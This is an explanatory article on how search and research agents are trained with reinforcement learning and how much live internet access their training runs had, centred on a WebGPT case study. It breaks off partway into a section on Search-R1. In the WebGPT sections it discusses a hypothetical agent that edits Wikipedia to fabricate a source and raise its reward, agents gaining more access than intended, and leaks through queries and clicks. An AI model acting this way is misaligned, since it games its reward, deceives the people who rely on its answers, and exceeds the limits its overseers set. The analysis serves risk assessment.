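# Live web access in reinforcement learning for search and research agents: what published training setups document

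## How search agents are trained, and where the internet can enter

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and answers a question from what it finds. A research agent does this over many steps and may end by writing a report. OpenAI described an early search agent, WebGPT, in 2021. Since early 2025, reinforcement learning (RL) has become the usual way to train such models. In RL, the model attempts a question, often several times, and a grader scores the attempts. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

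During training, a search agent may query a stored collection of documents on the developer's own machines, a program that imitates a search engine, or the real internet. These options differ greatly in network exposure, meaning everything a training run could send to or receive from outside systems: destinations, kinds of request, volume, credentials and records kept.

### One training question, step by step

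*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) gives an example question that is roughly this: for which novel did the father of the author of *Time's Arrow* win the Booker Prize in 1986? A model that does not know the answer has to search one step at a time, because the second search needs a name from the first.

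The training software gives the model the question and tells it to reason first, put any search query between one pair of markers, and put the final answer between another. The model then generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reasons that it needs to find out who wrote *Time's Arrow* and writes a search query. When the query's closing marker appears, the software pauses generation, runs the query, and pastes the results after it as plain text. Generation then resumes. The model reads that the author is Martin Amis, son of Kingsley Amis, searches again, and writes *The Old Devils* between the answer markers. One complete attempt, including all its tool calls and its final answer, is called a rollout.

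Developers cap the length of a rollout. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) allows ten turns and 8,192 tokens. Developers also have to decide what happens when the model makes a malformed tool call. The algorithm in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sentence telling the model to think again, while *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ends the attempt with a reward of zero.

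The model produces only text, so the software that receives its query determines whether a search reaches the internet. A developer can swap that software without changing anything else. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) reports two training runs with identical settings, one using a local Wikipedia corpus and the other using live Google results bought through Serper, a company that sells search results to programs. The local run was about 13 times as fast. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a local store of tens of millions of documents with an interface designed to match those of real search services, so a log of the model's queries could look much like one from the live web.

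### From a score to changed weights

Developers often train a search agent with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before applying RL. They collect worked examples, each a full record of reasoning, searches, results and answer, and train the model to reproduce the steps. Coelho and colleagues ran a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 15,000 questions and kept the 6,300 attempts that followed the required format and reached the correct answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, consider SFT good at teaching the form of a tool call but limited beyond that, because a model that copies finished records cannot learn directly from tool failures or variation in retrieval. By their account, RL requires questions with known answers, an environment to search in and a dependable way of scoring, but no expert examples.

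The score is usually an outcome reward, a single number for the whole rollout that the grader computes from the final answer alone. Exact match gives 1 if the answer matches the reference word for word and 0 otherwise, while token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the agent answers "The Old Devils by Kingsley Amis" and the reference is "The Old Devils", exact match gives 0. F1 conventionally ignores the article, so two of the answer's five remaining words are in the reference and both of the reference's remaining words are in the answer, which gives a score of 4/7, or about 0.57. Other developers give a second language model the question, the answer and the reference and ask it to judge the answer, which Wan and colleagues found to work much better than F1 as a training signal.

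No grader of this kind scores the searches in between, so the algorithm has to use a single reward to adjust what may be thousands of tokens. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, does this with a second network, the critic, which learns to predict how much reward will follow from each point in a rollout. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the result was than the critic predicted. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It also removes the incentive to push any token's probability outside a narrow band around its old value, to limit how far a single batch can move the model.

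Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, does without the critic, which according to Jayadas and colleagues is typically as large as the model in training. Instead the software runs a group of n rollouts on the same question and compares each with the rest:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, std is the standard deviation, and Aᵢ is the advantage assigned to every token the model wrote in that rollout. If two of five rollouts name the right novel and earn 1 while the other three earn 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The two successes get an advantage of about 1.22 and the three failures about −0.82. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question even though all the searches were run.

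Running a group of rollouts for each question also multiplies traffic, which directly affects network exposure. Jayadas and colleagues used 64 questions per update with five rollouts each, and early in training their model made about 6.5 tool calls per rollout. Each update to the weights therefore took about 2,000 searches, all of a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, counted 45.8 million search queries and 27.4 million page requests over a full RL run, also to local copies. By their estimate, commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for the same volume.

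When an agent uses tools, its rollouts contain both tokens the model wrote and tokens the software inserted. If the update covered both, it would train the model to produce (or, after a failure, to avoid producing) the retrieved passages, which Jayadas and colleagues describe as "corpus text it never chose". The software therefore masks tool output so that only the model's own tokens count toward the loss. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways. Its average exact-match score over seven sets of questions was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without.

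Even with masking, the retrieved text stays in context while the model writes its next query and its answer, so it affects which rollouts earn a reward. A misleading web page can still change the weights through the tokens the model writes after reading it.

### Four stages at which a project may use the web

Developers may use the internet when they create training questions and example trajectories for SFT, when the model produces rollouts during RL, when a grader scores those rollouts, and when they evaluate or deploy the finished agent. Live web access during RL refers only to tool calls in training rollouts that send requests to real search engines or websites as the rollouts run.

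A project can use the live web before and after RL without using it during rollouts. To build their corpus, Qu and colleagues sent about 220,000 queries to Serper and added some 22 million real web pages. They made their example trajectories by running another developer's agent with online search tools. The RL rollouts then used only the stored pages, and a language model compared each answer with the reference. For evaluation, the agent used the live web, with Serper for search and a service called Jina for reading pages. Coelho and colleagues similarly used a stored web crawl for their search tool during training, then switched the same tool to live Serper results afterwards.

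Grading also requires network access when the judge runs on another company's servers, though a program that compares two strings needs none. Wan and colleagues took their improved training reward from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, so scoring an answer presumably meant sending it to Google along with the question and the reference answer. This traffic occurs during RL and belongs in any account of network exposure, but it is not live web access by the agent, because the agent does not choose where the request goes and never reads the reply.

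### Kinds of access, from least to most exposed

Within the rollouts themselves, exposure depends first on what a single tool call can do.

| Kind of access | What leaves the training cluster | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus | Nothing, if the collection sits on the developer's machines | Stored passages or pages |
| Simulated search engine | Nothing, or queries to whoever hosts the simulating model | Results that a model invented or selected |
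| Live search results only | Queries and an account key, to a search company | Titles, web addresses and short extracts |
| Live search plus page reading | The above, plus requests for pages on sites the agent picks | Page text, or a summary of it |
| Interactive browsing with forms and logins | The above, plus clicks, typed text, passwords and cookies | Altered pages, logged-in sessions, confirmations |
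| Sandbox that runs code with a network connection | Anything a program can send to an address the network rules permit | Files, software and data of any kind |

A fixed corpus is a stored copy, such as a Wikipedia dump or a crawl of millions of sites, so searching it sends no requests to the original sites. If another institution hosts the corpus, queries travel over the network, but only to that host.

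A simulated search engine uses a program, usually a second language model, to supply the results. ZeroSearch is the standard example, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) says the motive is to avoid the cost and noise of real search engines. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains agents in wholly fictional worlds. *REDSearcher* uses "simulated" differently, to describe a fixed corpus of real documents stored locally.

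Live access begins with the search API, a paid service that returns search results to a program. Every query goes to the company that runs the API, not to the sites in the results. The model can't change where a query goes, but it can put any text in it, including parts of the training question or of earlier results.

A page fetcher downloads a web page and turns it into text, which also lets the agent choose which sites to contact. In Wan and colleagues' setup, the model supplies a web address and a question, Jina's service retrieves the page, and a small Gemini model answers from its contents. One tool call may therefore involve two outside companies besides the site itself. An agent with only search and page reading has read-only access, so it cannot fill in forms, log in or post. This limits what the agent can change more than what it can send, because a web address can itself contain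 text. Even the limit on changes is incomplete, since a badly built site may act on a simple page request.

An agent that can submit forms and log in to sites can open an account, post a comment or place an order. Repeating a question against a stored corpus is harmless, but five rollouts of a task that involves posting could leave five posts on somebody's site.

A sandbox is an isolated computer in which the agent's code runs. Without a network connection, it gives the agent no new way to send anything out of the cluster. With one, the agent can do much more than send search queries. A few lines of code can download a package, contact a long list of addresses or upload a file, unless network rules block it. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) lists a Python interpreter among its agent's tools, alongside search and page visits. The tool's name alone does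 not show whether the machine running the code has a network connection.

A single project can also use different kinds of access at different stages. The Tongyi team describe testing their training methods in a local replica and then using the real environment for the final training, and the survey reports the same sequence for WebSailor-V2. For both agents, whether they had live web access during RL depends on the training phase.

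## How to tell from a publication what a training run could reach

Developers seldom describe a training run's network exposure in one place. They may name a search tool in the method section and the company behind it in a footnote, and a configuration file may show that training used something else. Readers can usually work out the exposure by answering eight questions, and it helps to take them in order. For example, once it is clear that a local index answered every query in the rollouts, the later questions about page fetching and caching take very little time.

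| Question | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| 1. Which stages used the web? | The sections on data, training and evaluation, each read separately |
| 2. What answered the agent's queries during RL rollouts? | Training details, the training script and its configuration file |
| 3. Did the agent read whole pages, and whose servers downloaded them? | Tool descriptions, footnotes naming a service, API keys in the setup instructions |
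| 4. Which actions and types of request could it make? | The list of tools, the prompt in the appendix, the tool code |
| 5. What did the developers block or cache? | Implementation details, configuration file |
| 6. How many requests did the run make? | Batch sizes and step counts, cost analysis |
| 7. Did code run with a network connection? | The description of the sandbox, its launch settings |
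| 8. What did the developers log, and did anyone review it? | Launch commands, system cards, incident reports |

### Working through the questions

The stages come first because a project can use the live web in some stages and not in others. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) first had a language model query a real search engine, then used the results to fine-tune a second model to imitate the search engine. During RL, the agent queried only this second model, so its rollouts did not use the web. At evaluation, every model they tested searched Google through a search API called SerpAPI.

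The training script and its configuration file are better evidence of what the rollouts could reach than a general description of the agent, because the same software often supports both live and local search. RLinf's *Tool Setup*, part of the documentation for a search agent called WideSeek-R1, shows that a single setting selects between them. With `online: True`, searches go to Serper and page requests go to Jina. With `online: False`, both go to a local service holding a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *Tool Setup* describes the local tools as typical for training and the live ones as the choice for evaluation on WideSearch, a set of test tasks. That is good evidence of the usual workflow, but only the configuration file from a particular run would settle which tools that run used. The code that Jin and colleagues released for Search-R1 can also use online engines such as Google and Bing, but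 its quick-start instructions launch a local server over Wikipedia.

Smaller clues can also help. The address `localhost` normally means that queries went to a program on the same machine. An API key suggests an outside service, though perhaps one used only for evaluation. A team may also thank a company for search credits in its acknowledgements. Jin and colleagues acknowledge research funders such as the US National Science Foundation, DARPA and Cisco, which is consistent with local retrieval but is weak evidence for it, because a team can buy searches without acknowledging the provider.

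If the agent read whole pages, the next step is to find out who downloaded them. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used its own cluster of 50 servers to handle searches and download pages, whereas Wan and colleagues left the downloading to Jina. Websites therefore received requests from the developer's machines in the first case and from Jina in the second. Jina could also record every page the agent asked for.

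A list of tools shows what the agent could ask for. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) lists four: web search, page visits, Wikipedia search and code execution. The type of request usually has to be found in the tool's code. Web software mostly uses a GET request to ask for a page and a POST request to send data, such as a completed form. But a POST request in the code doesn't show that an agent could post to websites. WideSeek-R1's local Wikipedia service takes its queries by POST, so a reader has to check where a request goes as well as its type.

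A cache reuses earlier results, so some tool calls cause no outside request. Zheng and colleagues reused the results of any identical search made within a set period, for example seven days. Blocking is easier to misjudge because developers filter different things. The same team removed potentially harmful questions from its training data, which affects what an agent is likely to look for but not which sites it can reach. Restricting sites requires something like a list of forbidden domains or a network rule.

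Where nobody has published a count of requests, there is often enough information to estimate one:

requests ≈ questions per update × rollouts per question × searches per rollout × updates

Sun and colleagues trained for 200 updates, with 64 questions per update and five rollouts per question, for a total of 64,000 rollouts. They estimate about 64,000 search requests, which would cost $586.70 from SerpAPI. That allows about one search per rollout, but their prompt lets the model search any number of times and both example rollouts they print contain two searches, so a real run could well have made more than 64,000 requests.

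Some papers give only enough detail to calculate an upper limit on tool calls. Zheng and colleagues ran 256 questions per update with 16 rollouts each and allowed up to ten tool calls per rollout, for a maximum of 40,960 tool calls per update. Wan and colleagues put the length of that training run at 34 updates, which would make the limit for the whole run about 1.4 million. The actual number of outside requests could be far lower, since rollouts may stop early and the cache answers repeated searches. It could also in principle be higher, because a single browsing call may download several pages.

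Code execution needs a separate check even when the search tool is local. The evidence to look for is a sentence about whether the code could make outbound connections, or a launch setting that turns networking off.

Training software commonly writes rollouts to a file, which makes review possible but doesn't show that anyone reviewed them. A publication provides evidence of review if it describes who read the rollouts, how many they read, or what automated checks they ran.

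### Stated, inferable or absent

Each question deserves its own grade, since a paper can be explicit about its search engine and silent about its sandbox.

An answer is *stated* if the developers give it directly for the RL stage in their paper, code or report. Naming SerpAPI under "evaluation" does not count as stating what the RL stage used. Default settings in released code count only if the developers identify them as the settings of the published run.

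An answer is *inferable* if it follows from what the developers documented plus a step of reasoning that the reader can write down. For example, if the training command starts a local Wikipedia index and the setup requires no search key, the queries probably stayed on the developers' machines. Writing the step down lets other people point out problems with it, such as a second script missing from the README.

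An answer is *absent* if the documents neither state it nor support an inference. This does not mean the answer is no, because a team may have used a blocklist or reviewed its logs without mentioning it.

A later paper can give a stated answer about runs its own authors carried out. It can't give one about other people's runs, although it can point to where one might be. If a paper and its code conflict, the launch command for the published model is probably the best evidence, but the answer should be downgraded to inferable until something explains the conflict.

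### Common misreadings

**Live search at evaluation.** A reader who skims a paper for the name of a search engine will often find the one used for evaluation rather than training. Sun and colleagues name Google as their "external search engine" in the experimental setup, but don't connect it to evaluation until the next sentence.

Zhou and colleagues collected example trajectories by having proprietary models search the live web. They then trained OffSeeker on finished records, first with SFT and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of completed attempts at a task and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. Neither method needs to search while it updates the weights. But to make the pairs, the partly trained model attempted each task several times, and those attempts needed search results from somewhere. "Entirely offline" therefore accurately describes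 the updates but not everything that went into them. The paper also reports an RL run with paid searches, a 50-update trial that cost about $350. The team ran this trial to measure the expense, and it did not produce OffSeeker.

The words *online* and *offline* can mislead because RL researchers also use them in a sense unrelated to the internet. In online RL the model makes new attempts as its weights change, while in offline RL it learns from stored attempts. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), defines an online environment as one with which the agent actively interacts, and its examples include Terminal-Bench, where the agent operates containerised computer systems. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) trains its agent on fresh GRPO rollouts, which is online RL, but the agent searches an "offline search engine" built from pages that the developers had already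 downloaded. Zhou and colleagues mark other teams' systems "On" or "Off" according to training procedure, then cite the same table as evidence that most of them used the live web, so an "On" in that table needs to be checked against the original paper.

Later papers can misdescribe what a system had access to during training, as happened with Search-R1. *ScholarGym* (2026) lists it among RL-trained systems and then names live web APIs as an obstacle for the whole group, although Jin and colleagues' instructions for Search-R1 use a local copy of Wikipedia for training. Sun and colleagues say in their review of earlier work that Search-R1 uses a static, local corpus, but in their results they say it relies on a real search engine.

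The second description appears to refer to a new run done for the paper. The same reward was used for every RL method in the paper's comparison, and the paper plots a training curve for "Search-R1 (using a real search engine)". Its scores for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with Google also match the scores it lists for Search-R1 at that size on all seven question sets. "Search-R1" can therefore mean the method or the original run, and a statement about live search may be true of one and false of the other.

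The terms "real-world" and "simulate" are evidence about access only if the paper also names the system that returned the results. Zheng and colleagues use "real-world environments" to mean live search engines and websites. *MM-DeepResearch* uses an offline engine "to simulate real-world search environments". Sun and colleagues write that they use Google, a real search engine, "to simulate real-world retrieval scenarios".

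### A worked example: R1-Searcher

Later papers seem to give conflicting accounts of R1-Searcher, a search agent from 2025. In their list of baseline systems for comparison, Zheng and colleagues describe it as adding "site:en.wikipedia.org" to each query, searching with Bing and summarising the first three pages of results. Further on, they describe it as "trained using local RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation), which means that during training the model was given passages retrieved from a stored collection to answer from. Wan and colleagues put R1-Searcher in a group they call "static & simulated web".

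The developers' documentation shows most of what the *R1-searcher* training run could reach. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in the README that "using a local retrieval for RL training" lets the model generalise to online search. The training commands they list are consistent with this. After launching Ray, software that spreads work across processors and machines, the user starts a program under the comment "Mount Wikipedia", then a server that computes rewards, then the training script. Evaluation has two scripts, one for local search and one for online search.

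The README's overview could still mislead someone who read no further, because it describes teaching the model "to invoke web search". The port number in one of the commands could also mislead, because the online evaluation script takes the same port, 5004, as the local Wikipedia program. The script's name and the surrounding text make clear which kind of search was running.

With the README as the source, the eight answers for the RL stage are these:

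| Question | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Local retrieval in RL; live search added at evaluation | Stated |
| What answered queries | A local Wikipedia index | Stated |
| Page fetching | None, since the index returned stored passages | Inferable |
| Actions | Search queries only; the format has no markers for other tools | Inferable |
| Blocking and caching | Little to block or cache with a local index | Inferable |
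| Outside requests | None from the search tool | Inferable |
| Code with a network connection | No code tool in the rollout format | Inferable |
| Logs and review | Rollout samples and training output saved to files; no mention of review | Saving stated, review absent |

These answers cover what the agent could do through its tools, not whether the training machines had an internet connection. The setup instructions include downloading Wikipedia files and software packages, so the machines were online at some point, but the agent had no tool for using that connection.

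It is unclear which local documents each index contains. The instructions cover preparing both a set of Wikipedia abstracts and a set of full articles. The training command loads an index named "hotpotqa", presumably the abstracts. The evaluation commands load the same index for the HotpotQA test questions, but for the other three test sets they load one named "kilt", which matches the name of the full articles' source. The network exposure would be the same with either set of documents.

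Before RL, Song and colleagues sorted training questions by how many attempts another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, needed to answer each one correctly. They labeled a question easy if it took fewer than 10 attempts and difficult if it took more than 20. The README does not identify what search system, if any, those attempts used, so readers cannot tell from it what the model could reach at that stage.

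The Bing description refers to evaluation. The results tables of Zheng and colleagues list R1-Searcher under "Web Search" in a column headed "Inference Environment", meaning the environment in which the finished model answered test questions. Their two descriptions are therefore compatible, because R1-Searcher was trained with local retrieval and tested with live search. The label from Wan and colleagues is also correct if "static" is applied to R1-Searcher and "simulated" to ZeroSearch.

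Song and colleagues say they used Google for their online test on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, while Zheng and colleagues name Bing. The discrepancy may arise because Zheng and colleagues set up their comparison differently. Both statements concern searches made after training, so neither changes the conclusion about what the RL run could reach.

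## WebGPT and its statement of live web access

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) states outright that OpenAI's search agent had live access to the web during training, and explains why its developers thought this was safe. For R1-Searcher, readers have to infer the access from a README and its commands. *WebGPT* also lists the agent's commands, the filters on what it could read, and enough training settings to calculate an upper limit on its traffic.

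The team fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Answers to these questions are a paragraph or longer and can't be graded by comparing strings, so OpenAI relied on human judgments of quality.

### The text browser

At each step, the software gives the model a written summary with the question, the part of the current page it has scrolled to, and its past actions. The model replies with one command. The software carries out the command and prompts the model again with only a new summary, so the model has no other record of earlier steps.

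Nakano and colleagues list the commands and their effects. The last column below is an inference from those descriptions.

| Command | Effect | Request to an outside system |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Shows a page of Bing results | Yes, to Microsoft |
| Clicked on link, with a link number | Opens the linked page | Yes, to the site |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next match | None |
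| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page | None |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, one to three times | Moves through the page | None |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page | None |
| Back | Returns to the previous page | Unclear, since the software may or may not have kept a copy |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer | None |
| End: Nonsense or End: Controversial | Stops without an answer | None |

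Any other text counts toward the limit on actions but has no effect.

When the model searches, the software sends the query to the Microsoft Bing Web Search API and turns the results into a simple page. When the model clicks a link, a script downloads the page's HTML and simplifies it with Readability.js, a Mozilla library that extracts the main text of a page. Other tools convert the result to plain text and extract the text of PDFs. If a page fails to load, the model receives an error message.

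WebGPT sees each link as a number with the link's text and, if the link leads to another site, that site's domain. It clicks a link by giving the number. It can put any text in a search query, but it cannot write a web address. This is narrower than the page tool in Wan and colleagues' setup, where the model supplies the address.

When the model quotes a passage, the software saves the quote with the page's title and domain. Browsing ends when the model stops it or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotes. If there is at least one saved quote, the model then receives the question and the quotes and writes an answer that cites them.

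OpenAI also filtered what the model could read to prevent cheating. The software removed search results and links that led to reddit.com or quora.com, so that the model could not copy answers from those sites. It also withheld any page that shared a 10-gram, normally ten consecutive words, with the question or with a reference answer if there was one. Removing a link stops the model from contacting the site through that link. The check for shared wording needs the page's text, so the script had presumably already downloaded a page before the software withheld it.

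### Demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning

GPT-3 had not been trained to use the browser's commands, so OpenAI first paid contractors to answer questions using a graphical version of the same browser. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each. OpenAI then trained the model to reproduce the contractors' commands, a form of supervised fine-tuning that the paper calls behaviour cloning.

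Next, contractors compared pairs of answers to the same question, each with its quotes, and chose the better one. OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons and used about 16,000 of them to train a reward model. This is a language model that scores an answer based on the question, the answer's text and its quotes. If one answer scores a point higher than another, a human has about a 73% chance of preferring it. OpenAI asked the contractors to judge whether a reliable quote or common knowledge supported each claim, not to research the claims independently.

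For RL, OpenAI started from the behaviour-cloned model and ran PPO in the browser, with 90% of the questions from ELI5 and 10% from TriviaQA. The reward was the reward model's score at the end of each rollout, minus a penalty for drifting from the behaviour-cloned model. The software picked a random limit of 20 to 100 browsing actions for each rollout. After each rollout, the model wrote 15 more answers from the same quotes without browsing again, which Nakano and colleagues found roughly halved the number of samples needed.

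They also tried best-of-n sampling, or rejection sampling, which doesn't change the model's weights. The model produces n answers to a question, and the one with the highest reward model score is selected. With the 175-billion-parameter model, human judges preferred the RL version to the behaviour-cloned version 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the behaviour-cloned model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. Combining RL with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone.

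OpenAI therefore left RL out of the three models in its main evaluation. The strongest of them, the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64 sampling, produced the paper's best-known results: human judges preferred its answers to the contractors' 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. OpenAI did train models with RL at all three sizes, and the comparison with behaviour cloning depends on those runs, so the lack of RL in the strongest model does not mean that WebGPT involved no live web access during RL.

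Training the headline models also involved browsing by a model. Behaviour cloning used finished records, but the reward model was trained on contractors' comparisons of answers that earlier versions of WebGPT had produced using the browser. Best-of-n sampling then increased web traffic when the models were used. Nakano and colleagues suggest it may work partly because the model can visit many more websites and then evaluate what it found. With 64 attempts per question and a limit of 100 browsing actions per attempt, a single question could lead to up to 6,400 actions.

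### How many requests the training made

The paper doesn't report the number of searches or page downloads during RL, but the PPO settings allow a rough calculation. In each PPO iteration, OpenAI collected 256 timesteps from each of 256 parallel browsing environments, then updated the weights. A timestep is one completion, a piece of text from the model such as a command.

256 environments × 256 timesteps = 65,536 completions per iteration

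OpenAI stopped training the 175-billion-parameter model after 18 iterations, or 1,179,648 completions. The 13-billion-parameter run stopped after 30 iterations and the 760-million-parameter run after 19. If all three runs used the same settings, they produced about 4.4 million completions in total, not counting any trial runs.

The number of web requests was probably far smaller, since only searches and clicks clearly cause one. Scrolling, finding text and quoting work on a page the software already has. Writing an answer doesn't require a request either, and the model wrote 16 answers for each browsing session. The software also split any text longer than 64 tokens into several completions, so one long answer or quote counted more than once.

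An example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose a typical session had 40 browsing commands, ten of them searches or clicks, and each of its 16 answers took three completions, which is about right for the sample answer printed in the paper. Each session would then use 40 + (16 × 3) = 88 completions and make ten requests. The 175-billion-parameter run would have had about 13,400 sessions and made about 134,000 requests. If half the browsing commands were searches or clicks, the number of requests would double. Even 1.18 million is not a strict maximum for the requests sent from OpenAI's machines, because one click can cause several requests if a site redirects the visitor.

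The request rate was also low. Nakano and colleagues say each iteration lasted multiple hours. If that means at least two, the model produced at most about nine completions a second on average, and its requests were split between Bing and the sites it visited.

The paper doesn't mention a cache, so it is unclear whether repeated searches went to Bing each time. OpenAI wrote the script that downloaded pages, so the requests to websites probably came from OpenAI's own machines, but the paper doesn't say where the script ran. None of the model's commands executes code. Nakano and colleagues note that people can inspect the whole browsing process behind an answer, which implies that the software could record it, but they don't describe anyone reviewing the RL rollouts for unwanted behaviour.

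### OpenAI's case that the access was safe

In a short section on risk, Nakano and colleagues write, "At both train and inference time, WebGPT has live access to the web". They warn that if the browser also let the model fill in forms, the model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer.

Such behaviour could arise without anyone intending it. A model that lacked a source for a claim might add the claim to a Wikipedia article, reopen the article and quote the new sentence. The reward model would receive the claim and the supporting passage, but no information about who wrote the passage. If the score went up, PPO would make the whole sequence of actions more likely, including the edit, even if the contractors had never demonstrated anything like it. According to Nakano and colleagues, RL would probably reinforce the behaviour if the model discovered it by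 chance.

The WebGPT paper considers the risk from the model very low because its browser can only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so the model has no direct way to edit Wikipedia. The paper accepts that a sufficiently capable system might find a way to gain more access than it was given, but judges WebGPT to be far less capable than that.

OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT is a little more cautious about the links. It says that following them "can have side-effects", and relies on the model being far from capable enough to exploit them dangerously. It adds that the risk grows with the model's capability and that OpenAI was working on internal safeguards.

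Nakano and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, the burden of proving that it is safe to give them web access, "even at train time", should also increase. They suggest tripwire tests, which would set up opportunities for misbehaviour in order to catch it early, but do not report running any on WebGPT.

### What the argument assumes

The safety case depends partly on links being harmless to follow. A click normally sends a GET request. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, says that such a request should not, for example, trigger an order in an online shop, but that the site's application has to ensure this because the web server cannot enforce it. The older HTTP standard, as reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, says that it is impossible to guarantee that a GET request has no side effects, and that these effects are intentional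 on some sites.

Roy Fielding, who co-wrote the HTTP standard, explained in a 2002 mailing-list message that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET request to be safe but does not require its results to be. If a GET request does damage, the fault lies with the site's implementation. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does not protect the site from an agent's click. Risky links are also not always obvious. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, written for web developers, questions the old practice of presenting a "delete" action as a link instead of a button, because users should be able to tell which actions are safe. A model choosing from a numbered list of links would have at least as much trouble as a user in telling safe links from risky ones.

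WebGPT's lack of logins reduces this risk considerably. Links that delete a record or place an order usually work only for logged-in users, and the browser had no command for entering a password. The remaining risk came from links that change something for any visitor, such as a badly designed confirmation link. Bing would seldom lead the model to one, although the paper does not estimate how often this happened.

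"Links that already exist" can include links that a site generates each time someone opens a page, so nobody could have checked them all in advance. A public page can even link to an address on the private network of whoever opens it. Unless OpenAI's script or a network rule refused such addresses, the model could have requested an internal page with an ordinary click. Nakano et al. credit two colleagues with computer security support and another with networking support, but don't say what protections they put in place.

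An agent can also leak information, and WebGPT could do so mainly through its search queries. Clicks disclose information too. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, a click sends the site the full address requested, and sites commonly log those addresses. WebGPT could disclose very little by clicking, since choosing one of 128 links on a page conveys at most seven bits, about enough for one character. It also had little to leak, because the training questions were public and the WebGPT paper describes no private data in the prompts. The same browser would be riskier for an agent working with confidential files.

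A further assumption is that RL would not discover and reinforce a harmful use of the browser. The penalty for drifting from the behaviour-cloned model protects against this less than it might seem to. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities differ. OpenAI stopped the 175-billion-parameter run at a divergence of about 12 nats per rollout (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). If the original model does something in a fraction q of rollouts and the trained model always does it, the divergence must be at least ln(1/q). A divergence of 12 nats is therefore enough, in principle, for a behaviour that originally occurred once in e¹² (about 163,000) rollouts to occur in every rollout.

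The small scale of the run was probably a better safeguard, because PPO can reinforce only behaviour that occurs in a rollout. In the 13,400 browsing sessions estimated above, a behaviour that the original model showed once in 163,000 sessions would have had roughly an 8% chance of occurring at all, and a larger run would have raised that chance.

The last assumption concerns the model's abilities, which Nakano and colleagues say only "seem" far below what escaping the browser's limits would take. They report no test, and for the idea that a capable system could gain further access they cite *Crystal Society*, a science-fiction novel. Their judgment was still reasonable, because WebGPT kept no memory between steps beyond a short summary and sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. But the argument offers little reassurance about stronger models, and incident reports from 2026 describe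 agents that exceeded the access their developers intended. Nakano and colleagues expected the case to weaken, but did not say what evidence would meet the higher burden of proof or who should assess it.

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton (2022), one of the four people who led the project, defends work like WebGPT against the concern that it encourages researchers to let AI "out of the box". He argues that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so only heavy restrictions would make a meaningful difference to safety, and those would hinder research in ways that are hard to justify. He favours evaluating the risks conservatively beforehand and monitoring the models. He sees a short-term advantage in letting models interact with the world, because problems come to light while the stakes are low and organisations learn to deal with them.

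Hilton's premise weakens the read-only argument for capable models. If such a model needs only a little access to do harm, limiting it to searches and links may not achieve much. The same premise could also justify stricter limits, since a higher risk makes it easier to accept hindering research more. Which conclusion is right depends largely on how dangerous the model would be without the web. Cutting off the web gains little if the model could do serious damage anyway, but it matters a great deal if the model could do damage online and could not escape a sandbox. Hilton acknowledges that there may be a period when models are in that position, and that precedents set earlier could make the period more dangerous, but says he does not find the argument persuasive.

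He does suggest thinking carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. WebGPT's task required none, since the model only had to answer questions. The hypothetical model that edits Wikipedia has the same task, but it makes the edit to score better. Restricting the tasks would not prevent this, so the model's commands have to be restricted as well.

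## Training on fixed corpora and simulated search engines

WebGPT sent its training queries to Bing. By contrast, several well-known search agents from 2025, including R1-Searcher and Search-R1, never contacted a public search engine during RL, although their developers describe them as learning to use one. R1-Searcher used a local Wikipedia index.

### Search-R1

Jin and colleagues' experimental setup states that every Search-R1 query went to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They describe Search-R1 as learning to search "with real-time retrieval", although no query reached a live source, and they begin the paper with the need for up-to-date information.

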